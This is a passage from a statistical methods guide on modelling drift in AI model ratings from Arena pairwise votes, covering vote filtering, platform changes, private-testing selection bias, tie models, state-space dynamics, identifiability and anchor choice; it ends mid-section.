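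Votes on repeated prompts carry less information than the same number of votes on different prompts. If a model answers a popular riddle badly, it will lose many votes for the same reason, and treating those votes as independent will make the margin of error too small. A riddle that spreads for a few weeks can also cause a rating change that looks like temporary drift.

Arena limits this by capping the number of votes it keeps on each high-frequency prompt (the 0.5% of prompts that appear most often). In July 2025 Arena reported that the cap removes about 10% of votes. Deleting every vote on these prompts would change the prompt mix more than necessary. In the log, 11% of votes on high-frequency prompts are "both are bad", compared with 17% for all frozen pairs, so deleting them all would leave a sample with a larger share of rejected answers. A separate cap for each period is safer than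 one for the entire log, because a single cap could remove most of a prompt's votes from one month and few from another.

Follow-up votes raise a different problem because each vote affects the context for the next one. In the interface that LMArena launched on 27 May 2025, a visitor can continue the conversation after voting. The platform then draws a new pair of models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" verdict, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side. LMArena numbers the votes in each session. About 70% are first votes, though one session reached 118 votes.

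When LMArena included these later votes, the scores of all Google's Gemini models fell, while those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped much less from the first vote to the second when it continued from another Gemini model's answer. So the later votes partly measure how well a model takes over a conversation that a different model began.

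An analyst comparing the periods before and after the change on 27 May 2025 should keep only first votes, as LMArena did when it compared prompts from the two periods. An analyst studying only the later period can include follow-up votes but should treat votes from the same session as related.

### Checking that the votes link all models

As with sports teams, the votes in each period must link all the models. Singh and colleagues cite the exact condition, from 1957, that however the models are split into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Otherwise maximum likelihood has no finite and unique answer. A simple script can check this by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of each decisive vote, then testing whether every model can reach every other by following the arrows.

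*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses data in which 129 models met in 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs (42%). That is dense enough for a single fit to all the votes, but many of these models were never on the platform together. No model in the log was present throughout the period from May 2023 to August 2024. The dated version gpt-4-0613 came closest, joining in June 2023. Only fourteen pairs of frozen models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024.

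Two groups of models can be linked by too few votes to compare them precisely. If only 20 decisive votes connect the groups in some week, and the models are evenly matched, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 78 points. This error affects every comparison across the groups, even if each group has thousands of votes of its own. An analyst should therefore check that the groups are linked and also count the votes across the weakest link.

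A state-space model can still produce ratings when a period fails the check, because it carries strengths over from earlier periods. But the gap between the groups then depends on old votes and on how much drift the model assumes. Merging the period with a neighbouring one is often better.

Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 votes among seven models with known strengths to show how missing comparisons can distort a ranking. When every pair could be compared, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When only some pairs could be compared, it misplaced four of the seven models. The researchers chose which pairs to exclude, so the result shows that a sparse network can produce such errors, but it doesn't establish how often they happen on Arena.

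### A dated record of platform changes

The table below lists changes that an analyst could mistake for drift in the models. The entries for 2023 and 2024 come from Chen and colleagues, and most later ones come from Arena's changelog. The last column gives each change's likely effect, which in most cases nobody has measured.

| Date | Change | What it can look like |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | New "both are bad" button | Fewer ties and decisive votes |
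| May 2023 to August 2024 | 56 edits to the code of the voting page, eleven of them at least 50 lines long | Sudden shifts in verdicts on the same pair |
| 27 May 2025 | New interface with follow-up votes | Gains for models that do well in longer conversations |
| 14 July 2025 | Stricter removal of repeated prompts and of prompts that ask for a model's identity | Losses for models that did well on popular prompts |
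| 23 July 2025 | Less weight for frequent match-ups, and a new formula for margins | New scores and wider margins without new votes |
| 5 August 2025 | Vote totals include votes against models no longer listed | A jump in votes while scores stay the same |
| 8 September 2025 | Removal of image requests sent to text models by mistake | A small shift in the prompt mix |
| 17 September 2025 | Removal of users with statistically unusual voting patterns | Wider gaps between models |
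| 16 October 2025 | Narrower definition of coding prompts, also for old votes | Changes in coding ratings only |
| 13 January 2026 | New data pipeline that applies filters more consistently | Larger shifts for models with few votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from direct chats count, with two bias corrections | A new prompt mix, fewer ties and revised older scores |

The September 2025 filter shows how changing which votes are counted can affect every gap at once. Arena said it removed users whose votes did not depend on the quality of the answers. Suppose a model wins 64% of careful votes, and 10% of all votes are coin tosses. The model then wins 62.6% of all votes, which gives it a lead of about 90 points instead of 100. Removing the coin tosses brings the lead back to 100, though neither model has improved.

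Arena made a larger change when it included votes from direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model of their choice. From March 2026 it turned 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began to count the votes. It then gradually added votes from March to May, so scores for those months could change after publication. Arena discards skipped votes, so every counted vote from this source has a winner. This lowers the overall share of ties even if voters are no more decisive than before.

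Arena found two biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each, so that the log-odds that A beats B in such a vote become

θ_A − θ_B + b + c × s

Here b is the advantage of the left-hand answer, and s shows whether A or B, if either, comes from the organisation behind the earlier turns. The fit estimates b and c together with the strengths. Without c, the fit would overrate organisations whose models people often choose for direct chats.

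Some of these changes affect how people vote, while others affect only how Arena processes the votes afterwards. The new interface could influence votes only from 27 May 2025, so any effect would appear in the 140k release as a break on that date. The filters of July and September 2025 could change published scores that were based partly on older votes, but not the August 2024 log, which was already public. An analyst who uses the log can therefore ignore everything in the table after August 2024, but should check the edits to the voting page. Chen and colleagues estimated the jump in "both are bad" verdicts at each of the eleven large edits. The jumps averaged 1.6 percentage points, the same as at 36 comparison dates.

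Changes in labelling can also look like changes in what people ask. In the 140k release, the share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell sharply. LMArena attributes most of the fall to using a different AI model to assign the labels. The difficulty tags in the older log do not have this problem, because LMSYS labelled all the prompts afterwards using one model and the same criteria.

The record needs regular updates. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies the changelog, lists two changes of method between 4 November and 3 December 2026. On 17 November, Arena changed how AI judges detect failures for its Alignment Index. On 18 November, it tied the scores in Agent Arena, a separate leaderboard for models that carry out tasks, to a fixed set of established models instead of the field average. Arena (2026) confirms the second change on its methodology page. The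 list includes no change to how Arena processes text votes. The record should also include new products, which may draw some visitors and prompts away from ordinary text comparisons. For example, Arena launched Agent Mode on 4 June 2026 (*Product Changelog*, 2026).

### Private tests, unequal sampling and retirement

The platform and the AI companies also influence which models collect votes and which scores become public. Singh and colleagues studied this in the most detail, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined about 2 million votes from public and private sources with past leaderboards. Several of them worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the arena, and they began the study after one of those models appeared less often than they expected.

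To find private models, they collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, but private testing was common. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models, on a platform that had evaluated just over 400 models in total.

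A company that tests several variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues showed this on the live platform by submitting the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. Ordinary noise was therefore enough to move a model several places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is just over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

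The paper's simulation of the gain from private testing is harder to use. One summary gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives it as about 50 points for twenty. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, because the gain should grow with the number of variants.

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Over periods of equal length, a model with a tenth as many votes has a standard error about three times larger. Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most, but Singh and colleagues found no sign that the platform did this.

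Unequal sampling does not by itself bias a Bradley–Terry fit. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the likelihood remains valid if the choice of pairs depends only on votes the analyst can also see. Private testing breaks this condition because the analyst never sees the variants a company discarded. According to Singh and colleagues, LMArena removes votes on private models from the data it releases.

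Ratings can also become outdated when models are retired. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% of models with open weights. A retired model collects no votes on newer prompts, and the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model that is unusually good at Russian may therefore be rated too low for today's mix of prompts.

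Singh and colleagues simulated votes on four models and two kinds of task, shifting the mix from one task to the other halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking. They chose models with extreme differences, including one that beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second, so the effect on Arena is probably smaller. A state-space model avoids mixing the two periods, but it cannot measure how a retired model would perform now. The retired model's estimate should stop at its last vote, or its margin of error should grow with every later period.

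More votes also give a company more data to train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of arena data. They tested the versions against Llama 3.1 8B on difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version trained with no arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version trained with 70% arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5% and 65.9% respectively. Training on arena data can therefore produce a real rise in arena strength with no matching rise elsewhere.

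### Arena's response and current rules

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score, limit the number of variants, retire proprietary and open models at equal rates, sample more fairly and list all retired models. LMArena was already revising its rules because of a dispute over Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to voters. It added the publicly released version and promised new rules. LMArena (2025) updated its policy on 27 May, about a month after the paper appeared.

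Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow private testing. A company may test several variants before release, with no stated maximum, and may withdraw an unreleased model. At least 20% of comparisons must involve only public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, the provider cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

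Since 18 September 2025, Arena has labelled scores from private tests "preliminary" until the model has collected enough fresh votes after its public release. A company that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

The policy also says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting can correct for how often Arena matched different pairs, but it cannot correct for a company choosing its luckiest variant, because the votes on that variant may all be genuine and properly weighted.

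### The best of ten equal variants

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A company submits ten equally strong variants, each with a true rating of 1,500. Each variant gets 1,000 decisive votes, so its score has a standard error of about 11 points. The company releases the variant with the highest score.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen variant therefore scores about 1.54 × 11 = 17 points too high, or 1,517. With two variants the average excess would be 6 points, and with 27 it would be 22. The published margin of about ±22 points does not account for this excess, because the formula assumes the winner was the only model tested.

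Fresh votes correct the score because they were not used to make the choice. If Arena replaces the old votes with 1,000 new ones, the expected score returns to 1,500. If it keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the score is still too high by an average of 8.5 points after 1,000 new votes and 3.4 points after 4,000. Under the policy, Arena waits for fresh votes before it removes the "preliminary" label, but the policy does not specify whether Arena then discards the earlier ones.

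A state-space model could easily misclassify this correction as model drift. The fresh votes amount to an eleventh test of an equally strong model, and each of the eleven tests is equally likely to give the highest score. The rating after release will therefore be lower than the winning score in ten cases out of eleven, even if the company never changes the model. If many companies choose their models this way, new models in general will seem to get worse soon after release.

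In practice, the variants usually differ in strength. If their true strengths had a standard deviation of 11 points, equal to the noise, the best of ten would score about 24 points above the average variant. Half of that lead would be real and would appear again in the fresh votes.

An analyst can avoid the problem by leaving out all votes cast before each model's public release. If the release date is uncertain, dropping the first few weeks of votes is a useful check. Bakshi and colleagues dropped each model's first four weeks to test whether launch periods explained their results.

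## Writing a time-varying rating model for AI systems

A state-space model of arena votes has an observation layer for the votes and a state layer for changes in the systems' strength. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) presents one template for rating players in many games. The template multiplies the probabilities of the players' starting strengths, the changes in strength between matches, and the results given those strengths. An analyst can replace each part separately. For an arena, the results part needs terms for ties and page layout. The other two parts need more work because AI companies release new versions instead of starting new seasons.

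### From a gap in strength to a vote

For a decisive vote in week t, with model A's answer on the left and model B's on the right, the observation equation is

logit P(A wins) = θ_A,t − θ_B,t + b + γ·z

Here b is again the advantage of the left-hand answer, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight voters place on each difference. Without b and γ·z, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate strength for each week. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version with any number of such terms, in which home advantage in sport is a special case. *DSArena* (2026), an arena for AI systems that analyse data, uses such a term to control for position.

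The position term matters most when some models appear on one side more often than others. If b is 0.1, the left-hand answer has an advantage of about 17 Arena points, and a fit without b would add that amount to the rating of a model that always appeared on the left. If every model appears equally often on each side, the advantage almost cancels out, and leaving b out shrinks a 100-point gap by less than a point. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) found something similar when an AI judge compared pairs of texts. With the order randomised, the details of the position term hardly affected the scores.

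Because the style terms change what strength means, an analyst should use the same ones throughout the period, but their weights in γ may need to change. If voters come to like long answers more and γ stays fixed, every model that writes long answers will seem to improve. *RSI Arena* avoids this problem by estimating its style weights separately for each of its two stages of voting.

### Ties

Of the votes on frozen pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, 64% were for one model, 19% were ties and 17% were "both are bad". The simplest approach is to drop the last two groups, as *What Wins a Vote?* does with the French votes. Chatbot Arena counted ties as half-wins and, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, gave a decisive vote twice the weight of a tie. Duffield and colleagues object that half-wins give no probability of a tie, so the rating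 model cannot predict the full range of results.

Two older models do give that probability. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a tie occurs when the difference a judge perceives is below a threshold. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) handles ties with a threshold of this kind. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

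P(A wins) = e^(θ_A) / S

P(B wins) = e^(θ_B) / S

P(tie) = ν e^((θ_A + θ_B)/2) / S

S is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Dividing the first line by the second gives e^(θ_A − θ_B), so the odds among decisive votes are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The Rao–Kupper model lacks this property, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out.

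A hypothetical pair of AI systems, A and B, shows how much the choice matters. At first, A wins 45% of all votes, B wins 25%, and 30% are ties. Later, ties rise to 40%, but A still wins the same share of the decisive votes.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead with 30% ties | A's lead with 40% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 102 points | 102 points |
| Count them as half-wins | 70 | 60 |
| Rao–Kupper | 78 | 72 |
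| Davidson, with a new ν each period | 102 | 102 |

Leads in different rows are on different scales, so ratings from different treatments are not comparable. The change along each row matters more for studying drift. When ties count as half-wins, A appears to lose 10 points, even though voters who chose a winner preferred it as often as before.

Dropping ties loses little precision when two models are close. A tie between them is no evidence about which is better, and counting it as half a win shrinks the estimated gap and its true standard error in the same proportion. A more serious risk is that the remaining votes are not typical. Chen and colleagues note that when voters reject more answers, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that remain.

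Davidson's model can also mislead if ν is the same in every period. It predicts more ties between closely rated models, so extra ties lead it to estimate narrower gaps. With ν = 0.9, for example, it predicts ties in 31% of votes between equally rated models, 26% at a gap of 250 points and 21% at 400.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 106,000 votes from Arena's text platform and found that the gap between two models' ratings barely predicted whether they would tie. Ties were less likely only in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, by 4% to 11%. The prompt mattered more. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity, and ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Any model can answer a very easy question, and two correct answers to a factual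 question may be identical.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether ties help predict later votes. They ran four rating systems through three sets of Arena votes in chronological order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Ignoring ties in the updates made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the test still included ties. Dropping the same number of votes at random did not help. The gain was largest for Elo, at 3%, compared with 1.1% for a Bradley–Terry system.

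These results support leaving ties out of the strength estimates, but the four systems all updated their ratings vote by vote, so the gain may be different in a fit to all the votes at once. Tang and colleagues also probably counted "both are bad" votes as ties, because ties made up 30% to 40% of each of their datasets, and the two kinds of vote together make up 36% of the 2023–24 log. If so, their figures mix prompts that were too easy with prompts on which both models failed, and the link between true ties and easy prompts may be stronger than they found.

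A model of arena votes can deal with this in two steps. The first step gives the probability that a vote is decisive, a tie or "both are bad", and the second uses the observation equation to give the winner of a decisive vote. Arnaudo and colleagues built their model of AI judges in a similar way: it first gives the probability that the judge mentions a feature at all, then the probability that each text wins on it. For an arena, the first step could include an equation such as

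log-odds of "both are bad" against a decisive vote = ρ_t − a_A − a_B + prompt terms

Here ρ_t is how strict voters are in period t, and a_A and a_B measure how acceptable each model's answers are. The prompt terms cover features such as language and difficulty. Ties need a similar equation with separate parameter values. The first step does not include strength θ, so the strength estimates depend only on decisive votes, and a change in strictness does not by itself alter the ratings. An analyst who only wants strengths can skip the first step, but it is needed to predict complete verdicts. Bakshi and colleagues improved on plain Bradley–Terry predictions mostly by modelling ties.

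Strong chess players draw far more often than weaker ones, and about 95% of correspondence games between top players end in a draw. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) therefore lets both the probability of a draw and the advantage of playing white rise with the average strength of the two players. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) adds strengths that change over time. The International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted the resulting rating system in 2023.

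Arena voters also treat strong and weak pairs differently. They rejected both answers in 20.4% of votes on the weakest third of frozen pairs, compared with 14.5% on the strongest third. If we replaced a_A and a_B with the models' strengths, as Glickman's model would, the changes in voters' standards over time could distort the ratings.

### How strengths move

The state layer can use any of four rules:

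| Rule | State equation |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | θ next week = θ this week |
| Random walk | θ next week = θ this week + random change |
| Pull towards an average | θ next week = μ + γ × (θ this week − μ) + random change |
| Jump | θ after the change = θ before it + jump |

In the third row, γ is the carry-over from the sports models, not the style weights, and μ is the level that strength returns to.

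A rating model can treat a system's strength as constant if the system, voters and prompts stay the same. Every vote then measures the same quantity, so old votes are as useful as new ones. A score fitted to all the votes at once converges to the true strength, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. The assumption of constant strength fails when a system changes. Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, give the example of two athletes, one improving and one declining, who have the same average over a season.

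A random walk suits a moving alias, whose provider may change the underlying system at any time. Its main setting is the innovation variance τ². Duffield and colleagues multiply this variance by the time since the competitor's last match, so the method works for gaps of any length. If drift has a standard deviation of 5 points over one week, a year without votes adds drift with a standard deviation of √52 × 5 ≈ 36 points to the uncertainty about a model's strength, but the estimate itself stays the same. Setting τ to zero keeps strength constant, so the analyst can fit frozen models and aliases together and give only the aliases a positive τ.

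Pulling ratings towards the average of the whole field would be harder to justify. Glickman chose a random walk for chess partly because an autoregression keeps changing the estimates of players who have no games. With basketball's weekly carry-over, a retired AI model would lose almost half its lead over the average in 25 weeks, even if it received no votes.

A rating model can instead pull each competitor's strength back towards its own long-run level. Holý and Zouhar (2022), in *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*, used this approach for national ice hockey teams at the World Championships from 1998 to 2019. It fitted better than constant strengths or a random walk. National teams last for decades and have a fairly stable pool of players, but an AI model that stays on a leaderboard for a few months has no comparable long-run level. The approach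 might still suit an AI service that gets worse at busy times and then recovers.

Jumps are the most realistic description of how providers change their systems. Willison noted in March 2025 that chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for OpenAI's current ChatGPT model, tended to change without warning. A random walk follows such a change too slowly. Suppose an alias gets 1,000 decisive votes a week against well-measured rivals, which gives each week's rating a standard error of 11 points, and the random walk has an innovation standard deviation of 5 points a week. If the alias's strength suddenly drops by 40 points, the estimate falls by about 15 points in the first week and takes four weeks to fall by 33. If the analyst re-estimates past ratings using later data, the fit also spreads some of the drop over the weeks before it happened.

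If the date of the change is known, the analyst can allow a large jump in that week alone. Adding a jump with a standard deviation of 50 points makes the estimate fall by 38 points in the first week, and the alias keeps its small weekly variance in other weeks. If the date is unknown, the analyst can model the random changes with a distribution that has heavier tails than the normal, which allows many small changes and a few large ones.

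The choice of rule depends on what the provider says about the system:

| Competitor | Rule | When to allow a larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Constant strength | Never in the main fit; as a check, give it a small τ |
| Moving alias | Random walk | In weeks when the provider announced a change |
| Alias with unannounced changes | Random walk with heavy tails | Any week |
| Dated new version | Constant strength | It enters as a new competitor |

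The small τ for frozen models is a check for changes in the prompts, which can raise or lower even a frozen model's strength. An analyst who sets τ to zero can miss the resulting change in strength or attribute part of it to an alias that happened to face the same opponents.

### Releases in place of seasons

In the sports models, a team carries part of its strength into the next season. An AI company can keep the old version of a model running beside the new one, so the two versions need separate strengths. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* helps by requiring companies that host someone else's model to control its versions. Arena has also listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 on an outside platform under separate names because the hosting was different. The rating model should likewise give each form of hosting that might affect the answers a separate strength.

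A new competitor needs a starting estimate. Glickman gives each chess player a starting mean and variance, based on earlier ratings where they exist and otherwise on players in general. For an AI model, the best guide is usually its developer's previous model of the same kind:

θ new version = θ previous version + usual gain + random difference

The usual gain is the average improvement from one release to the next, and the analyst estimates the variance of the random difference from past releases. The predecessor chosen for a small, cheap model should also be small and cheap. If a developer has no earlier models, the starting mean can be the average of other recent entrants. An average of every model ever listed would usually be too low, because models have improved over time.

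In an invented example, a developer's leading model has a rating of 1,450, and its releases have typically gained 40 points with a standard deviation of 30. The next version therefore starts at 1,490. If its first 100 decisive votes alone give a rating of 1,520, with a standard error of about 35, the estimate rises to 1,503, or to 1,516 if 1,000 votes give the same rating.

The starting estimate makes early ratings more stable, but it can favour developers with a good record. Suppose a second developer's new model starts at 1,430, with the same standard deviation of 30, and gets the same results as the first. After 100 votes its fitted rating is 34 points below the first model's, and after 1,000 votes it is still 7 points below. This gap may give the best forecast, but on a public leaderboard, models with the same results should have the same rating. An analyst should refit with a very wide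 starting distribution and report any rank that depends on the developer's record.

Direct votes between the old and new versions also help measure the gain. They should not be the only evidence, because Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models are more decisive than their ratings imply.

### What the votes cannot identify

Some quantities stay unknown however many votes an arena collects, because different values of them predict exactly the same votes.

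Votes depend only on the gaps in strength between models, so an analyst can't use them to detect a change that all the models share. The analyst has to set the overall level arbitrarily, once for the whole period if strengths are constant, or once for each week if they vary weekly.

A random walk hides this problem without solving it. Suppose 40 aliases each follow a random walk with a standard deviation of 5 points a week. The votes give no information about their average movement, but the model assumes that their changes are independent with mean zero. The fit therefore estimates that the average did not move, with a standard error of only 5/√40 = 0.8 points, which comes entirely from these assumptions. If all 40 providers improved their systems by 10 points in the same week, the fit would still show no change and a narrow margin of error.

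The equation for "both are bad" votes needs its own strictness term ρ_t and should not share strengths with the equation for winners. These votes judge answers by an absolute standard, so if strong pairs get fewer of them, a fall could show that the whole field has improved, but only if voters stay equally strict. Glickman's chess model would use draws in this way if its settings stayed fixed, since its draw probability depends on the players' average strength as well as on the gap between them. In an arena, this approach would give badly wrong answers. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so a model with a fixed link between strength and rejection would estimate almost no progress in between. The share rose steadily on pairs of frozen systems, so the same model would estimate that those systems had become worse.

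We also cannot use the votes to determine the unit of strength separately from the amount of noise in people's judgements. If the probability that A wins depends on (θ_A − θ_B)/s, where a larger s means noisier voting, then doubling both s and every strength leaves that probability unchanged. Duffield and colleagues therefore set s to 1 and the average starting strength to 0, and the Arena scale also uses a fixed s.

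The choice is harmless within one period, but s may differ between periods. If s rises from 1 to 1.25 because voters become less careful, every estimated gap shrinks by a fifth, so a gap of 100 points becomes 80. The votes would look the same if all the models had moved closer together. Among frozen pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed at about 66.5%, with a 95% interval of ±1.9 percentage points for the total change. Roughly calculated, the typical gap could therefore have grown or shrunk by up to about 12%.

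Finally, the votes cannot separate model drift from evaluation drift. An AI model's strength in any week is the sum of two parts:

θ_M,t = what the system contributes + what the judging contributes

Suppose a moving alias loses 20 points against ten frozen models. Its provider may have made the system worse, or visitors may have started asking for more of what it does badly. A fit that attributes all 20 points to the system predicts the votes exactly as well as one that attributes them all to the judging, or half to each. Telling these explanations apart requires information from outside the votes, such as a provider's notice of an update or the alias's answers to a fixed set of prompts on different dates. The assumption that frozen models have constant strength also comes from outside the votes, because it is based on what providers say about their versions.

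### Centring each month

Whether the strengths sum to zero or one competitor has a fixed value determines which models' ratings appear to change over time. The choice makes no difference in a single table of ratings, because both rules give the same gaps between competitors.

Lu and colleagues normalise the scores at each time point. That works when the same competitors are present throughout, but new and better models keep joining an arena. Chen and colleagues estimated that an average model from the August 2024 votes would score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting ties as half-wins. In August 2024, 80% of model appearances were by models rated above every model on the platform in May 2023.

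A score of 78% corresponds to a gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.78 / 0.22) ≈ 220 points

The average rating rose by about 15 points a month over 15 months. If an analyst sets the average to zero each month, an unchanged model will seem to lose about 15 points a month.

The average rating rose from 823 to 1,067, or about 245 points before rounding, which is somewhat more than 220. A 245-point gap would give an expected score of 80%. The 78% is lower because it averages the scores of many pairs, and the curve that converts gaps to scores flattens at large gaps. A few very uneven pairs therefore raise the average gap more than they raise the average score. In rating points, the apparent loss is about 16 a month.

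Chen and colleagues set the rating of gpt-4-0613 at 1,000. On that scale, it was 177 points above the average for May 2023, the month before it joined, and 67 points below the average for August 2024. Centring the ratings each month would make its rating appear to fall by about 245 points, even though the model never changed.

Such a fall would also distort the estimate of drift. The changes in a random walk have a mean of zero, so the model would treat a steady loss of 16 points a month as a series of random changes of about that size. The estimated innovation standard deviation would be about 16 points a month even for models with no drift.

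These figures depend on how the analyst averages the ratings. Chen and colleagues weighted models by how often they appeared, so a popular new model counted for more than an old, rarely used one. An unweighted average of all listed models would change at a different rate. The figures also depend on counting ties as half-wins. Ratings fitted only to decisive votes rank the models almost identically, but the gaps between ratings would usually be wider, and so the monthly loss would be larger.

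Holý and Zouhar make the teams' long-run levels sum to zero and let the average for any one year vary. They avoid monthly centring because it would distort how strengths move. For an arena with frozen models, it is simpler to hold those models' strengths constant and measure everything else against them.

### When the anchor moves

A fixed anchor solves the problem of new entrants, but only if the anchor itself does not change. If the anchor is model K with a rating of 1,114, the published rating of any other model is

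rating of M = 1,114 + (strength of M − strength of K)

with both strengths in Arena points. If K becomes 10 points weaker, its own rating stays at 1,114 and every other rating rises by 10. The gaps between the other models remain correct, so the error is invisible in any one month's table and appears only when someone compares months.

If the anchor follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 5 points a week, every frozen model will seem to drift by the same amount. After 25 weeks, the frozen models' ratings will typically have moved about 25 points, all in the same direction. If a model also has its own drift with a standard deviation of 5 points a week, its apparent weekly change will have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The apparent changes of two such models will have a correlation of one half, even though their real changes are independent. An analyst who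 sees all the ratings rise or fall in the same week should therefore check the anchor first.

When an analyst fits each week separately, noise in the anchor spreads to every other rating in the same way. With only 250 decisive votes a week, the anchor's standard error is about 22 points. A good anchor therefore needs many votes as well as a fixed version.

Chatbot Arena's former anchor, Mixtral-8x7B, was a reasonable choice by these standards. Its weights were public, and it was one of the eight models whose answer length passed the stability test of Chen and colleagues. But it joined only in December 2023, so no vote on it can link the earlier months to the later ones. Several other models that passed the test could share the work:

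| Model | Months in the log | Appearances | Trend in answer length, % a month (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | May 2023 to June 2024 | 59,852 | −0.1 (0.9) |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 to August 2024 | 96,284 | +0.1 (0.7) |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | November 2023 to August 2024 | 98,857 | +1.0 (1.0) |
| claude-2.1 | November 2023 to April 2024 | 39,426 | −0.4 (0.8) |
| mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 | December 2023 to August 2024 | about 81,900 | −0.1 (0.7) |

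A system's behaviour can change even if its answer length stays stable, so several anchors are safer than one. If four anchors drift independently by 5 points a week, their average drifts by 2.5 points. Averaging does not remove changes that affect all the anchors alike, such as a shift towards prompts that suit newer models. Three of the five models in the table are versions of GPT-4, so their errors may well be related.

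The average of a group of anchors can also jump when one of them leaves. Suppose four anchors have ratings of 1,000, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,300, and the analyst fixes their average at 1,100. If the strongest retires and the analyst keeps the average of the other three at 1,100, every rating rises by 67 points. The analyst can prevent this by giving each anchor its own constant strength, estimated from all its votes, so that the remaining anchors keep the scale in place. The fit can then place gpt-4-0314 and models that joined after it left on the same scale, as long as the anchors in between overlap and have enough votes.

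## Fitting the model and testing it on simulated votes

Standard algorithms fit the rating model by estimating every AI model's strength in every week and the innovation variance, which sets how far those strengths tend to move. Telling whether the estimated drift is real is harder, because a few months of votes contain little information about slow change.

### The fitting loop

Duffield and colleagues describe the general procedure. For weekly arena votes it has five steps:

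1. Predict each model's strength for the new week from last week's estimate. A model that joins this week gets a starting estimate instead.
2. Add the innovation variance τ² to the uncertainty of each moving alias. The uncertainty of a frozen model stays the same.
3. Update the predictions with the week's votes, weighting each by its precision. Then repeat steps 1 to 3 for the next week, up to the last one.
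4. Go back from the last week to the first and correct each week's estimate using the estimate for the week after it. This is called smoothing.
5. Compute a new value of τ² from the smoothed strengths and start again, until the value stops changing.

The third step resembles an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, except that it also keeps each strength close to its predicted value. The more precise the prediction, the more evidence it takes to move the strength away from it.

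The last two steps together form an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. If τ is the only unknown setting, it is simpler to try twenty values and keep the one with the highest likelihood. The first three steps also produce the probability of each week's votes given all earlier votes, and the likelihood of a value of τ is the product of these probabilities.

### One update in numbers

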